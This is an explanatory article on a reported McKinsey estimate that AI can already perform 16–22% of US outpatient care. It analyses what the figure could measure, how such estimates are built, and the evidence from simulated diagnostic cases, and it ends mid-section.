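# McKinsey's 2026 estimate that AI can already perform 16–22% of US outpatient care

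## What McKinsey reported, and when

In the week of September 28, 2026, the management consultancy McKinsey & Company published an estimate, in a report, that artificial intelligence (AI) can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States. Outpatient care is care that patients receive without being admitted to a hospital, such as doctor's appointments, clinic visits and telehealth consultations. Shortening the claim to "a fifth of healthcare" or "a fifth of medical work" would broaden it to include inpatient care, such as intensive care and major surgery.

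The source for the figure is one sentence by Heather Landi (2026), a reporter for the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. She wrote on Friday, October 2, that McKinsey had issued a report earlier that week asserting that "AI already can perform 16% to 22% of U.S. outpatient care". Her article was mostly about Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s claim on Tuesday of that week that AI can give patients a better informed second opinion than any doctor in the country, and physicians' objections to it. McKinsey's report was not accessible, so its exact title, authors, date, length, wording of the figure, and any other forecasts or recommendations are unconfirmed.

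The one plausible source is "The AI-powered future of care", an article listed on McKinsey's *Insights on Healthcare* page. It appears among the most recent articles, directly below an outlook dated November 11, which would fit a release some weeks earlier. Its one-line summary begins "AI won't replace clinicians" and adds that AI can improve quality, increase access and reshape the workforce, payments and patient volumes. The listing gives no date or percentage for the article, so the match is a guess. If it is right, reading 16% to 22% as the share of doctors the country could do without would contradict the article the figure comes from.

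Landi's use of "already" makes this a claim about existing technology rather than a forecast. "Can perform" refers to ability, not to how much care AI delivers today. The top of the range is more than a third larger than the bottom, which could reflect two scenarios, two methods or uncertainty in the estimate. Landi's sentence also doesn't specify whether the percentage is a share of visits, working time, tasks or spending.

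### McKinsey's role in healthcare

McKinsey sells advice to companies and governments. Senior partner Patrick Finn is the global leader of its healthcare division, the Healthcare Practice. The firm sorts its healthcare publications roughly by audience: providers (the hospitals and practices that deliver care), payers (mainly insurers), companies that supply them with services and technology, and public health bodies.

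Besides advising clients, McKinsey reports in a description of past projects that it installed software for a medical group with several specialties. One module suggested the next best action for a patient, and another used generative AI to draft care plans. By the firm's account, the project enabled more than 5,000 care management actions, identified about $70 million in medical cost improvements and raised the share of patients who completed an annual wellness visit. These results come from the company that sold the work, and they have no comparison group. The project does show that McKinsey has a commercial stake in AI for outpatient care.

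McKinsey has also described a larger role for AI in healthcare in other recent publications. The introduction to the podcast episode *Patrick Finn on how tension can lead to healthcare’s reinvention* presents advances in AI as a chance to rethink how organizations deliver, coordinate and pay for care. *The real future of work in healthcare* gives more concrete examples. It describes organizations that start with AI agents, programs that carry out a sequence of steps on their own, in lower-risk back-office work and then extend them across billing and collections, where the firm cites productivity gains of up to 40 percent "in our experience". The article also envisages agents that guide patients through administrative, clinical and financial steps, while human financial specialists handle the harder conversations. Most of this is administrative work, and a 40 percent productivity gain in billing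 would not raise the share of outpatient care that AI can perform unless McKinsey counts billing as care.

In an earlier working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Nikhil Sahni of McKinsey and his co-authors estimated that wider adoption of AI could save 5 to 10 percent of US healthcare spending, or roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. They based the estimate on specific uses of existing technology and judged the savings attainable within five years without loss of quality or access. Comparing this estimate with the 2026 one doesn't show how much AI's potential has grown, because the earlier estimate covers money saved across all of healthcare, while the 2026 figure is the share of outpatient care that AI could perform. Care performed by AI still costs money, and someone may still have to check it.

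### Terms needed to read the figure

The National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that surveys medical practices, estimated that Americans made about one billion visits to office-based physicians in 2019, or a little over three per resident. Total outpatient volume is larger, because that estimate excludes hospital outpatient clinics. Outpatient care ranges from renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets to cataract surgery with same-day discharge, and how much of the work AI can do differs enormously between the two.

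A **task** is one separable piece of a clinician's work. In a visit for a sore throat, for example, a clinician asks how long it has hurt, looks into the throat, takes a swab, reads the result, decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic, explains the decision and writes the note. Current AI can ask the questions, interpret a test result, propose a treatment, explain it and draft the note, but it cannot take the swab. This visit would count as zero if the rule were to include only visits AI can finish alone, or as five tasks out of seven if the rule were to count each task separately. A national estimate needs a rule of this kind, and the choice can change the result substantially.

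Landi's wording suggests that McKinsey's figure is an estimate of **technical potential**, the share of work that existing technology could do if ability were the only limit. That differs from **adoption**, the share that AI actually does. Suppose that software could handle every routine prescription renewal in a clinic, but state law requires a doctor's signature on each one and the clinic has never bought the software. Technical potential for that task is then 100% and adoption is zero.

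Adoption is harder to measure, and the usual surveys measure it only loosely. Open Minds' *50% Of Health Care Organizations Have Implemented Generative AI Tools*, a trade summary of a McKinsey survey, reports that 25% of healthcare organizations had implemented generative AI in late 2023, 47% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Open Minds calls the increase steady, though nearly all of it came between late 2023 and 2024. The survey also counts organizations rather than the work AI does, so half of them could report using AI even if it did only one percent of the work. A hospital chain where a few doctors dictate notes to an AI system counts the same as one that has rebuilt its clinics around the technology.

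When McKinsey surveyed the industry on where generative AI had the greatest potential, respondents most often named administrative efficiency. More than half chose clinical productivity. McKinsey adds that organizations delivering care are moving beyond mostly administrative uses.

The last distinction is between **AI-assisted care**, in which AI does part of the work and a clinician decides, and **autonomous AI**, which completes a piece of care without a clinician approving it first. A tool from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is an example of assistance, since the doctor still sees the patient. Hughes (2026) reported in August, in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, that the tool uses AI to pull insights from patient records for office visits and that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it.

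By November, people in the industry were openly discussing the more radical prospect of autonomous AI doctors. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported that an executive from a maker of wearable devices spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors" at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. The expert predictions she relayed ranged from AI that lets primary care doctors manage more patients to AI that replaces them. She wrote that these ideas gained seriousness earlier that month, when Oura, which makes a ring that tracks heart rate and breathing, announced that it planned to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. The planned acquisition is evidence of what investors expect, but it does not establish that AI can safely treat patients unsupervised.

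"Perform" could mean that AI assists a clinician or that it does the work alone. If McKinsey counted assisted work, a clinician may still have to read and approve every item in the 16% to 22%, and the share of time saved could be far smaller. If it counted only what AI can complete alone, the claim is much stronger and needs much stronger evidence.

### The economic setting

McKinsey's interest in how much care AI can take on is part of a longer argument about productivity. The firm's November 11 outlook, *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond* (Patel and Singhal, 2026), estimates that healthcare delivery productivity fell about 1 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, while productivity in the broader private economy grew 2 percent a year. Over six years, that leaves healthcare delivery about 6 percent less productive than at the start and the private economy about 13 percent more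 productive. The healthcare figure is based on federal data on output per hour worked in private community hospitals, so it is weak evidence about doctors' offices, where much outpatient care takes place. Patel and Singhal also note that health spending per person rose about 3.5 times between 2000 and 2025, while healthy life expectancy improved by only eight months. They expect money to move toward cheaper settings, and project that earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization will grow 6.7 percent a year at ambulatory surgery centers, which operate on patients without an overnight stay, against 3.7 percent at hospitals. They estimate that productivity gains and technology-enabled redesign together could raise providers' margins by up to one percentage point if managers act, which is modest beside the headline figure on AI. Both estimates can be right, since one concerns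 profit margins and the other a share of care, but a large technical potential evidently need not produce a large financial gain by 2030.

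## What the 16–22% is a share of

Landi's sentence gives no unit for McKinsey's estimate, so it is unknown what the 16% to 22% is a share of. It is also unclear which specialties and procedures the estimate covers, whether it includes administrative work, and why it is a range. The figure could therefore mean at least four very different things.

McKinsey uses different units for different questions, so its other estimates don't settle what the 16–22% is a share of. Sahni and his co-authors measured AI's potential in dollars of health spending. According to Fortune's *When AI meets healthcare how should payers react* (2026), McKinsey estimates that 65% to 80% of jobs at a typical health insurer revolve around transactions such as claims processing, and that AI could fully automate all or almost all of them. McKinsey Health Institute's *Primary care, reimagined*, which documents a model of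 the country's primary care capacity, counts visits of about 30 minutes. McKinsey's summary of "The AI-powered future of care", which may be the report itself, mentions workforce, payments and patient volumes, which would fit a share of time, spending or visits equally well.

### Four possible denominators

- Share of visits: the number of visits that AI could complete from start to finish, divided by all outpatient visits. A visit that AI can only partly complete adds nothing.
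- Share of clinicians' time: the minutes of work that AI could take over from clinicians, less the minutes they would spend checking it, divided by all the minutes they spend on outpatient care.
- Share of tasks: the number of tasks that AI could do, divided by all tasks in outpatient care. A ten-second task weighs as much as a ten-minute one.
- Share of spending: what patients and insurers now pay for the care that AI could perform, divided by everything they pay for outpatient care. This is the current price of that care, not the money AI would save.

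Analysts who start from clinicians' jobs tend to measure time or tasks. For example, in *The next medical provider*, the venture capital firm Primary examines specific clinical roles to find work that could shift to AI agents. Such an analysis can show how a nurse's or doctor's day might change, but not how many patients could do without an appointment.

### One clinic, several percentages

A hypothetical clinic shows how much the four measures can differ. It has 100 patient contacts, counting both visits and prescription renewal requests.

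| Type of contact | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes | Price each | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | 20 | 5 | 100 | $20 | $400 |
| Routine visit | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | $120 | $6,000 |
| Complex visit | 30 | 40 | 1,200 | $250 | $7,500 |
| All contacts | 100 | | 2,300 | | $13,900 |

If AI can handle only the renewals, it performs 20% of contacts, which is within McKinsey's range, but those contacts account for only 4.3% of clinicians' time and 2.9% of spending. If the renewals arrive as messages and an analyst counts only the 80 visits, AI's share is zero.

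Now suppose that AI handles a fifth of the minutes in every contact, for instance by summarizing records and drafting notes. It does 460 minutes of work, or 20% of the total, but completes no visits. Its share of spending is zero if an analyst credits each fee to whoever completes the visit, and 20% if the analyst splits each fee in proportion to minutes worked.

Counting tasks requires a further assumption about how finely to divide the work. If a renewal consists of three tasks, a routine visit of seven and a complex visit of ten, there are 710 tasks in all. Renewals account for 8.5% of them, and writing the note, which is one task in each of the 80 visits, accounts for 11%. But an analyst could just as well split note-writing into three tasks: drafting the text, choosing the billing codes and filing the result. Software that writes the notes would then do 240 of 870 tasks, or 28%, with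 no change in what it can do.

If AI takes over this clinic's simplest contacts first, it must handle 16 to 22 of the 100 to reach 16–22% of contacts, about 33 to 40 to reach that share of clinicians' time, and about 35 to 42 to reach that share of spending. In this clinic, the claim is therefore roughly twice as strong if it refers to time or spending rather than contacts.

Real practices vary in the same way. McKinsey Health Institute assumes that a family doctor handles 15 visits a day, a general internist handles nine, and a geriatrician (a doctor for older patients) handles seven. A family doctor's day therefore counts more than twice as much as a geriatrician's in a national total of visits.

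### Consequences for patients, staff and cost

If McKinsey counted visits, AI could handle 16 to 22 of every 100 without a clinician. Those patients might get an answer immediately, even at night, but they would depend on software to notice if something was wrong. Other patients might wait less for an appointment. Clinics would probably save less than 16–22% of their staff time, since the visits AI can finish alone are likely to be short. In the example, once AI takes over the renewals, clinicians have 20% fewer contacts but still work almost 96% of their former hours, because the average contact lasts 27.5 minutes instead of 23. Patients and insurers could save at most $400, minus the cost of the AI.

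If the 16–22% is a share of time, it would affect staff more than patients, who would still see a clinician. A family doctor who has fifteen 30-minute visits a day spends seven and a half hours with patients, and 16% to 22% of that is 72 to 99 minutes. Whether costs fall depends on what the clinic does with the time it saves. If the clinic in the example fills its 460 free minutes with the same mix of patients, it can take on 25 more contacts, because the average one now needs only 18.4 minutes of a clinician's time. At unchanged prices, its bills rise by a quarter, from $13,900 to $17,375, which adds to total spending. The clinic could instead cut working hours, which would reduce its costs but leave patients waiting as long as before. Of the two predictions that Pifer Parduhn relayed, the one that AI will let primary care doctors manage more patients requires only a share of time like this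 one, while the one that AI will replace those doctors requires it to complete whole visits, and far more than a fifth of them.

McKinsey's *The real future of work in healthcare* notes that taking 20 percent of the tasks out of a role rarely takes out 20 percent of the cost, because the employee usually moves on to work that makes better use of their training and the employer has to pay for the technology. The article adds that very few roles consist entirely of work that AI can take over. A share of tasks can therefore indicate how jobs might change, but not how many will be lost. For outpatient clinics, McKinsey proposes merging several jobs, including those of medical assistants, social workers and the staff who help patients with bills, into a single "care continuity partner" who coordinates a patient's care, so that patients have one person to call instead of four.

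Insurers could use a share of spending to work out how much of their outpatient bill is for care that AI could perform, but not how many patients or staff that care involves, since a few expensive visits can outweigh many cheap ones. The share would also not be a forecast of savings, because those depend on the price of AI care. If AI care cost half as much as the care it replaced, a 20% share of spending would produce a 10% saving, and if AI companies charged the old price there would be none. KevinMD's *Artificial intelligence disrupts health care delivery* (2026), a physician's essay, describes who will pay for AI consultations, and how much, as a big unanswered question. Clinics that lost the income would also have to decide whether they could keep the same staff.

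### Specialties, procedures and paperwork

Which kinds of care the denominator includes matters as much as the unit. Outpatient care includes specialists' clinics as well as primary care, the general care that patients usually seek first. McKinsey Health Institute calculated from insurance claims that adults with metabolic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure make an average of 6.7 primary care visits and 15.1 specialist visits a year. Primary care accounts for 31% of these visits but only 19% of the spending on them, because a specialist visit costs about twice as much. If AI could perform only primary care visits, it would have to perform 52% to 72% of them to reach 16% to 22% of the combined total. If McKinsey left specialists out, 16% to 22% of primary care visits would be enough, which is a much smaller claim. Landi's wording suggests that the estimate covers all outpatient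 care, but a one-sentence summary could easily omit a restriction to primary care.

Including procedures would lower AI's share without changing what AI can do, because it would add work to the total that software can't perform, such as removing a mole or injecting a knee. If the clinic in the example also did 25 minor procedures, the renewals would drop from 20% of its contacts to 16%. Excluding hands-on work, including physical examinations, would raise the percentage, but the figure would no longer describe outpatient care as a whole.

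Including the work of administrative staff would probably raise the estimate. McKinsey says that AI and other tools can now automate up to 50% of administrative work in healthcare, and that administrative staff in US health systems outnumber doctors and nurses together by about two to one. If everyone in those three groups worked equal hours, administrative staff would do two thirds of the work, and automating half of that would cover 33% of all hours, well above 22%, before counting any clinical work. This calculation is crude, because 50% is a ceiling, health systems include hospitals, and the comparison leaves out other workers such as medical assistants. Still, it is a hint that the 16–22% does not cover the full working time of clerks and billing staff. Any accurate measure of clinicians' time, however, would include the paperwork they do themselves, and note-writing alone could account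 for a good part of the 16–22%.

The gap between 16% and 22% could also come from scope. The lower figure might cover only care that AI can finish alone, while the higher one might also include care that a clinician has to approve. The two ends could even be in different units. In the example, AI that handled five of the renewals and 17 of the routine visits would account for 22% of contacts and 16% of clinicians' time. If the range applies to the roughly one billion office visits of 2019, the gap is about 60 million visits a year. The midpoint, 19%, is not necessarily the best single estimate, because the two ends may both be correct measures of different things.

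### Cases that are hard to count

If AI could do everything in a routine 20-minute visit except a three-minute physical examination, it could do 85% of the work but could not complete the visit. If all 50 of the clinic's routine visits were like this, and AI could do nothing else, its share would be zero by visits and 37% by time. A medical assistant could examine the patient and enter the findings, which would free the doctor, but the patient would still have to travel to see a trained person. An analyst who counted only doctors' time would record that whole visit as work for AI. The examination is also hard to separate from the rest of the visit. A doctor who feels an unexpected lump starts asking different questions and may have to retake the history.

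A routine complaint can also hide a serious illness. Most people with heartburn have nothing worse, but a heart attack can feel much the same. If 1,000 people contacted clinics about heartburn and ten of them were having a heart attack, software that sent everyone home with antacids would be right in 99% of cases but miss all ten heart attacks. An essay on KevinMD gives a secondhand account of a *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, which did acceptably on routine cases but underrated the urgency for about half of the patients who needed emergency evaluation. The essay attributes this to the chatbot's inability to predict which patients would get worse, for instance those with asthma. Since emergencies are rare in outpatient care, a figure measured as a share of visits could look good despite such failures.

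The third difficulty is that AI can add care. If the clinic offers a free AI consultation and 20 people use it who would otherwise have sought no care, AI performs 20 of 120 contacts, or 17%, while the clinicians have as much work as before. If five of those people then come in for a routine visit, AI still performs 16% of contacts, but the clinicians have 100 more minutes of work, which is as much as automating every renewal would save.

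*AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System* (2026), an analyst note from the investment research company PitchBook, projects that AI will increase the use of care in the near term and reduce it in the long term, with costs rising more than use. Added care is not necessarily wasted. McKinsey Health Institute's estimate of demand includes the visits that undiagnosed and untreated people would make if 90 percent of adults with the conditions it studied received the same standard of care. An AI consultation that brought some of these people to a doctor would lead to care that the estimate counts as needed, but it would not perform any of today's care. An estimate of technical potential should therefore exclude such consultations from both the numerator and the denominator. A measure of adoption would include them in both, so AI could reach 16% on that measure without replacing any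 visits.

### Recognizing a routine case in advance

To count the visits that AI could complete, analysts have to sort visits into suitable and unsuitable ones, but clinicians often learn which kind they have only during the visit. For example, a prescription renewal is no longer routine if the patient mentions fainting. Analysts who work from insurance claims or medical records can already see the clinician's diagnosis. They can label a visit "heartburn" because a doctor has considered a heart attack and ruled it out. At the start of the visit, AI has only the complaint and the patient's file.

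A clinic can judge whether some patient contacts are routine almost entirely from the patient's record. For example, before AI renews a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years, the clinic can check that recent readings and blood tests were normal and that the dose hasn't changed. A hidden problem is then unlikely, though still possible. New symptoms are much harder to judge in advance, because the purpose of the visit is to find out what they mean.

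The clinic could instead let AI start every visit and hand over to a doctor at the first warning sign. Patients would no longer have to be sorted perfectly on arrival, but AI would complete fewer visits. Suppose that, judged in hindsight, AI could complete all 50 routine visits in the example, and that six of the 30 complex visits look routine at first. A cautious rule might send five of those six patients to a doctor, along with 15 patients whose problems were routine. AI would then complete 35 routine visits instead of 50, and it would still miss one complex case. To catch that case, the clinic would probably have to hand over even more routine visits. An estimate made in hindsight therefore overstates the share of visits that AI could safely complete alone, and the size of the error depends on how many missed cases patients, doctors and regulators will accept.

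The problem is much smaller if the 16% to 22% is a share of time or tasks and consists mainly of AI assisting clinicians. Software can draft a note whatever the diagnosis, and a clinician is there to notice anything unexpected. But then the figure is also no reason to think that a fifth of patients could skip the appointment.

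## How such an estimate is made and what it depends on

Neither Landi's report of McKinsey's result nor the summary of "The AI-powered future of care" on McKinsey's website describes a method. Any such estimate needs a count of the care, a way to divide it up, someone or something to judge how much of each part AI can do, and a standard for what counts as doing it, and a careful one also includes a check against real patients. All five are unknown for McKinsey's estimate of 16% to 22%.

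### What each step can do to the result

An estimate like this depends partly on its data source. Insurance claims cover most billed visits and record a diagnosis and a price, but they don't show how long the doctor spent or what the patient asked. They also leave out unbilled work such as answering messages. Electronic records can show how clinicians spend their time, but often for only one health system. Labor statistics cover working hours in every occupation but include no patient data.

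Even descriptions of the same job differ. Primary describes a primary care doctor's day as 20 visits of 15 minutes, plus 40 messages from patients and hours of writing notes in the evening. The McKinsey Health Institute describes a family doctor with 15 visits of 30 minutes a day. If AI could save each doctor 90 minutes a day, it would save 30% of the first doctor's visit time and 20% of the second's.

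Some of McKinsey's health figures come from in-house models. Patel and Singhal, for example, based the findings in their outlook on a "healthcare value pool model" that the firm updates every year. If the outpatient figure came from a similar model, outsiders would need McKinsey's inputs to repeat the calculation.

An analyst can divide care by diagnosis, type of visit or task. Broad categories group together patients with different needs. "Diabetes" includes both a patient whose blood sugar has been steady for years and one who has started losing sight, so a single figure for the share of diabetes care that AI can perform will be wrong for both.

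The analyst also has to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, because only automated work belongs in an estimate of what AI can perform. McKinsey's *The real future of work in healthcare* proposes that hospital wards eliminate, automate or reassign many routine tasks, which could let them manage with fewer registered nurses per patient and more staff with lower-level licenses. If a 25-bed ward with one registered nurse for every five patients went from five nurses to four, registered nurses' hours would fall by 20%, but some of that work would have gone to other staff and some would have stopped.

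The estimate depends partly on who judges what AI can do. Doctors and engineers could rate the same task very differently, because doctors know what can go wrong in a visit and engineers know what software can do. McKinsey could have asked either group, used its own consultants, or had a language model do the rating. It could also have relied on test results, but if the tests used simulated cases, someone would still have to judge how well the results carry over to a clinic.

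**Standard of quality.** This may matter more than anything else. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Type of visit | Share of all visits | Visits AI handles correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up on a stable prescription | 10% | 99% |
| Minor infection | 12% | 96% |
| Check-up for a chronic disease | 18% | 92% |
| Everything else | 60% | under 80% |

The same AI software can perform 10% of these visits if it has to be right 98% of the time, 22% if it has to be right 95% of the time, and 40% if it has to be right 90% of the time.

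If AI must instead be "as good as a doctor", the result also depends on how good doctors are. Suppose doctors are right in 98% of follow-ups, 97% of infections, 91% of check-ups and 85% of everything else. AI then passes on follow-ups and check-ups but fails on infections, and its share is 28%.

McKinsey could have tested its estimate on a random sample of real visits by having AI work through them alongside the clinicians and asking independent doctors to compare the results. If the raters had expected AI to manage half of the visits and it managed 35%, the estimate would need to shrink by the same proportion, from 16–22% to about 11–15%. Without such a test, the figure is a forecast of how AI would do, although Landi's sentence is in the present tense.

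McKinsey Health Institute published a technical appendix for its model of primary care capacity, though it offers the findings "as is" and leaves readers responsible for how they use them. The appendix covers only that model, so it can't supply the details missing from the outpatient estimate.

### The general formula

Whatever the unit, the calculation usually comes down to a weighted average:

**share = sum of (volume of each category × fraction AI can perform) ÷ total volume**

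Volume can mean visits, minutes, tasks or dollars. The data supply the volumes, and the judges supply the fractions.

Suppose that 40% of outpatient care is routine and the analyst assumes AI can perform none of the other 60%. If AI can perform 40% of the routine care, the estimate is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16% of all outpatient care. If it can perform 55%, the estimate is 22%. Two raters who disagreed by 15 percentage points about the share of routine care AI can perform could therefore produce McKinsey's full range.

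The size of the routine category affects the result just as much. With the fraction at 0.55, the result is 16.5% if 30% of care is routine and 27.5% if half of it is. If the routine share ranges from 35% to 45% and the fraction from 0.40 to 0.55, the result ranges from 14% to 25%. The estimate also assumes that AI can do none of the non-routine care. If AI could do even a twentieth of it, the estimate would rise by three points, from 16–22% to 19–25%.

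Different inputs can produce the same estimate, so readers can't work backward from the result to find them. An analyst gets 22% if simple visits make up a quarter of all care and AI can do 88% of them and nothing else, which means software takes over those visits almost completely. An analyst also gets 22% if AI can do 22% of every kind of care, which makes it an assistant in all of them.

McKinsey's estimate for health insurers is a simple use of the formula that counts nearly all transactional jobs as automatable. According to Fortune, another 10% to 25% of jobs are knowledge work, such as pricing insurance or reviewing medical care, where McKinsey expects generative AI to raise productivity by up to 50%. A worker who is 50% more productive does the same work in two thirds of the time, so counting those savings would add at most 3 to 8 percentage points to the total. The total can depend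 as much on whether this kind of assistance is included as on how good the software is.

### McKinsey's estimate for all US work

The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm, has described its own method in much more detail. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Nothing connects their method to the outpatient report, but it shows how McKinsey has turned judgments about technology into a national percentage. It has four steps:

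1. Using federal labor statistics and O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of what each job involves, the researchers broke down about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities.
2. For each activity, they worked out which abilities people use to do it. These can be physical, such as fine motor skill, cognitive, such as logical reasoning, or social and emotional.
3. They compared the level of ability that each activity requires with what existing technology can do, including technology that developers have shown only in a laboratory.
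4. They added up the hours people spend on the activities that technology could do and divided them by all hours worked.

Yee and colleagues explain in their notes that the total covers only paid work. It includes the work of a paid home health aide but not the care a daughter gives a sick parent at home.

Of the 57%, software accounts for 44 points and robots for 13. Work that requires no physical ability makes up 65% of hours, so software could do about two thirds of it. Physical work makes up the other 35%, and robots could do a little over a third of that. The researchers use the word "agents" more broadly than usual, for all the software, including some that isn't AI.

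The 57% is also the lower of two estimates, based on what the researchers call the late scenario of expert estimates. The early scenario gives 65%. The names suggest that the experts disagreed about how soon technology would reach a given level of ability. The European edition of McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* also uses the late scenario for its main chart. McKinsey's outpatient range could similarly combine 16% from cautious experts with 22% from optimistic ones, but that is a guess.

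The method can produce an estimate that is too high or too low. Including laboratory demonstrations makes the estimate higher than one limited to products a clinic could buy. But the researchers derived the necessary abilities from how people do the work now, and machines often do it differently. A nurse needs dexterity to wrap a blood pressure cuff around a patient's arm and pump it up by hand. With an automatic cuff at home, the patient wraps the cuff, and the device inflates it and takes the reading. A method based on how the nurse does it could classify the whole activity as work for a robot, even though a cheap device and some software would be enough.

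Yee and colleagues' results for healthcare jobs suggest why a figure for outpatient care might be well below 57%. They put registered nurses and psychologists among the "people-centric" occupations, which have the least potential for automation. Across that group, physical activity that current technology can't replicate takes up about half of working hours. Medical assistants are in a different group, where people, software and robots could each do a substantial part of the work. The results cover each occupation across all settings, so nurses in intensive care are counted together with those who give vaccinations in a clinic.

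The researchers say that 57% isn't a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades, as electricity took more than 30 years to spread. In Fortune's *The next competitive edge in business*, the institute calls the number "striking but easily misunderstood". To put a dollar value on automation, the researchers multiplied employment and wages in each occupation by the adoption they expect by 2030 in a middle scenario, rather than multiplying the national wage bill by 57%. The result was $2.9 trillion a year. Putting a dollar value on 16–22% of outpatient care would require a similar assumption about adoption.

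### Other estimates of AI's potential in healthcare

In 2023, Sahni and his co-authors estimated that AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending. AI has improved greatly since then, so the estimate is now out of date.

Much of the saving could come from paperwork. In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, a later version of the paper, Sahni, Stein and colleagues put administrative costs at nearly 25% of health spending. For all of the savings to come from administration, without AI treating any patients, those costs would have to fall by 20% to 40%.

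Primary's 2026 estimate starts with the clinician's working day. The firm examined three roles, including the primary care doctor, and scored how far AI could take over the administrative and clinical work in each. It assumes a doctor manages several AI agents at once and remains accountable for what they do. Primary compares this to software engineering, where AI has made individual engineers far more productive, but concedes that clinical work is less predictable than code and takes longer to check.

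If agents save a doctor three hours a day but checking their work takes one, the net saving is two hours. Primary, a venture capital firm, has a financial interest in a high score. It makes money when the young companies it owns shares in become more valuable, and a large market for clinical AI agents would help any of those companies that sell them.

| Estimate | Result | Share of what | Basis |
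|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's outpatient report | 16–22% | Outpatient care, unit unknown | Unknown |
| Yee and colleagues | 57% | Paid US work hours | Abilities that about 2,000 activities require, compared with existing technology |
| Sahni and colleagues | 5–10% | US health spending | Savings from specific uses of AI within five years |
| Primary | Scores by role | Clinicians' working days | An investor's analysis of three roles, with a doctor in charge |

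The 57% figure includes robots and software that isn't AI, and the outpatient figure may not measure hours, so comparing the two doesn't show that AI is three times as good at other work as at outpatient care.

The 5–10% and 16–22% estimates could both be right. Suppose that outpatient care makes up a third of health spending, that AI can perform 20% of it by cost, and that AI care costs half as much as the care it replaces. AI would then save 3.3% of all health spending. Savings in hospitals and insurance offices could bring the total into the range that Sahni and his co-authors estimated. To compare the estimates, an analyst would have to convert them to the same unit, for the same care, with the same assumptions about checking and adoption. McKinsey's outpatient figure can't be converted unless its unit is known.

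### Objections to the method

#### Judgment in place of measurement

Critics can object that these percentages are mostly opinions, even though they look like measurements. In the 57% study, the hours come from federal data, but whether technology can do an activity is a judgment. Nobody tested whether software could do the 2,000 activities in real workplaces.

The best defense of such an estimate is that nobody can measure a national potential directly before the technology is in use, and that averaging many judgments removes much of the error. Suppose that raters misjudge each of 2,000 equally large activities by about 20 percentage points, at random in either direction. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about half a point. With 20 categories instead of 2,000, it would be off by about 4.5 points, which is most of the width of McKinsey's outpatient range. So it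 would help to know how finely McKinsey divided outpatient care.

Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share, however. If they have all seen the same impressive demonstrations and overrate AI by a fifth, 16–22% should be 13–18%, however many categories there are. They could also be too pessimistic, especially if they last tried a chatbot a year ago. A range based on their disagreements wouldn't reveal either mistake. Only a comparison with real care would, so the objection is strong against any estimate that lacks one.

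#### Tasks that depend on one another

The formula adds up parts of care as if they were separate, but in a visit each step depends on the ones before it. If AI does each of the seven tasks in a sore throat visit correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right in 81% of visits. An analyst who required 95% accuracy would count AI as able to perform every task, even though it would not meet that standard for the whole visit.

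Handing work over also takes time. A doctor who receives a patient history taken by AI may want to repeat the most important questions. A list of tasks doesn't include the time for this repeat questioning because nobody had to do it before.

Defenders of the method can answer that clinics can change how the visit works. Yee and colleagues argue that the largest gains come from redesigning whole workflows rather than automating one task at a time. For instance, patients could answer an AI's questions at home, so that the doctor starts with a complete history and a list of points to confirm. A later step can also catch an earlier mistake, so 81% is too pessimistic.

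Radiology shows that AI can take on part of a job while people continue to do the rest. Yee and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models to help analyze images. Nationally, the number of radiologists grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024. Because radiologists still make the decisions, this supports counting AI-assisted work by the task. It offers little support for a claim that AI can complete a fifth of visits alone, which should be tested on whole visits.

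#### McKinsey's commercial interest

McKinsey sells advice on AI to the organizations that read its reports. A large estimate of what AI can do, combined with evidence that clients are getting little out of it, is a strong sales argument because the firm can offer to close the gap. Another of its articles, "The health system CEO imperative", makes nearly that argument in its summary, which tells hospital executives that health systems have enough AI but are "short on impact" and need a transformation led by the CEO. In their November outlook, Patel and Singhal expect earnings from healthcare consulting to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2030.

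The McKinsey Global Institute says that no company, government or other institution commissions or funds its research, and that McKinsey's partners pay for all of it. That rules out a client paying for a particular result, but the broader interest remains because the partners earn their money from clients. The statement covers only the institute, and it isn't clear that the institute produced the outpatient report.

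A better defense is that McKinsey often publishes findings that make AI harder to sell. Yee and colleagues chose 57% for their headline when they could have used 65%, and warned that adoption could take decades. Sahni and his McKinsey colleagues wrote their paper with David Cutler, a Harvard economist. A commercial interest is a reason to check a number, not proof that it is wrong. Publishing the categories, their volumes and the fraction assigned to each would let others check the outpatient estimate. A skeptical doctor could then replace the fractions that look too high and recalculate the total.

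## How much outpatient care AI has been shown to perform

Researchers have tested AI most often on written cases, less often on real patients whose doctors stayed in charge, and only occasionally on patients it handled alone. Its most impressive scores come from written cases, but showing that AI can complete a fifth of visits would require evidence from patients it handled alone.

### Simulated cases

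On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together on a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes how both the system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

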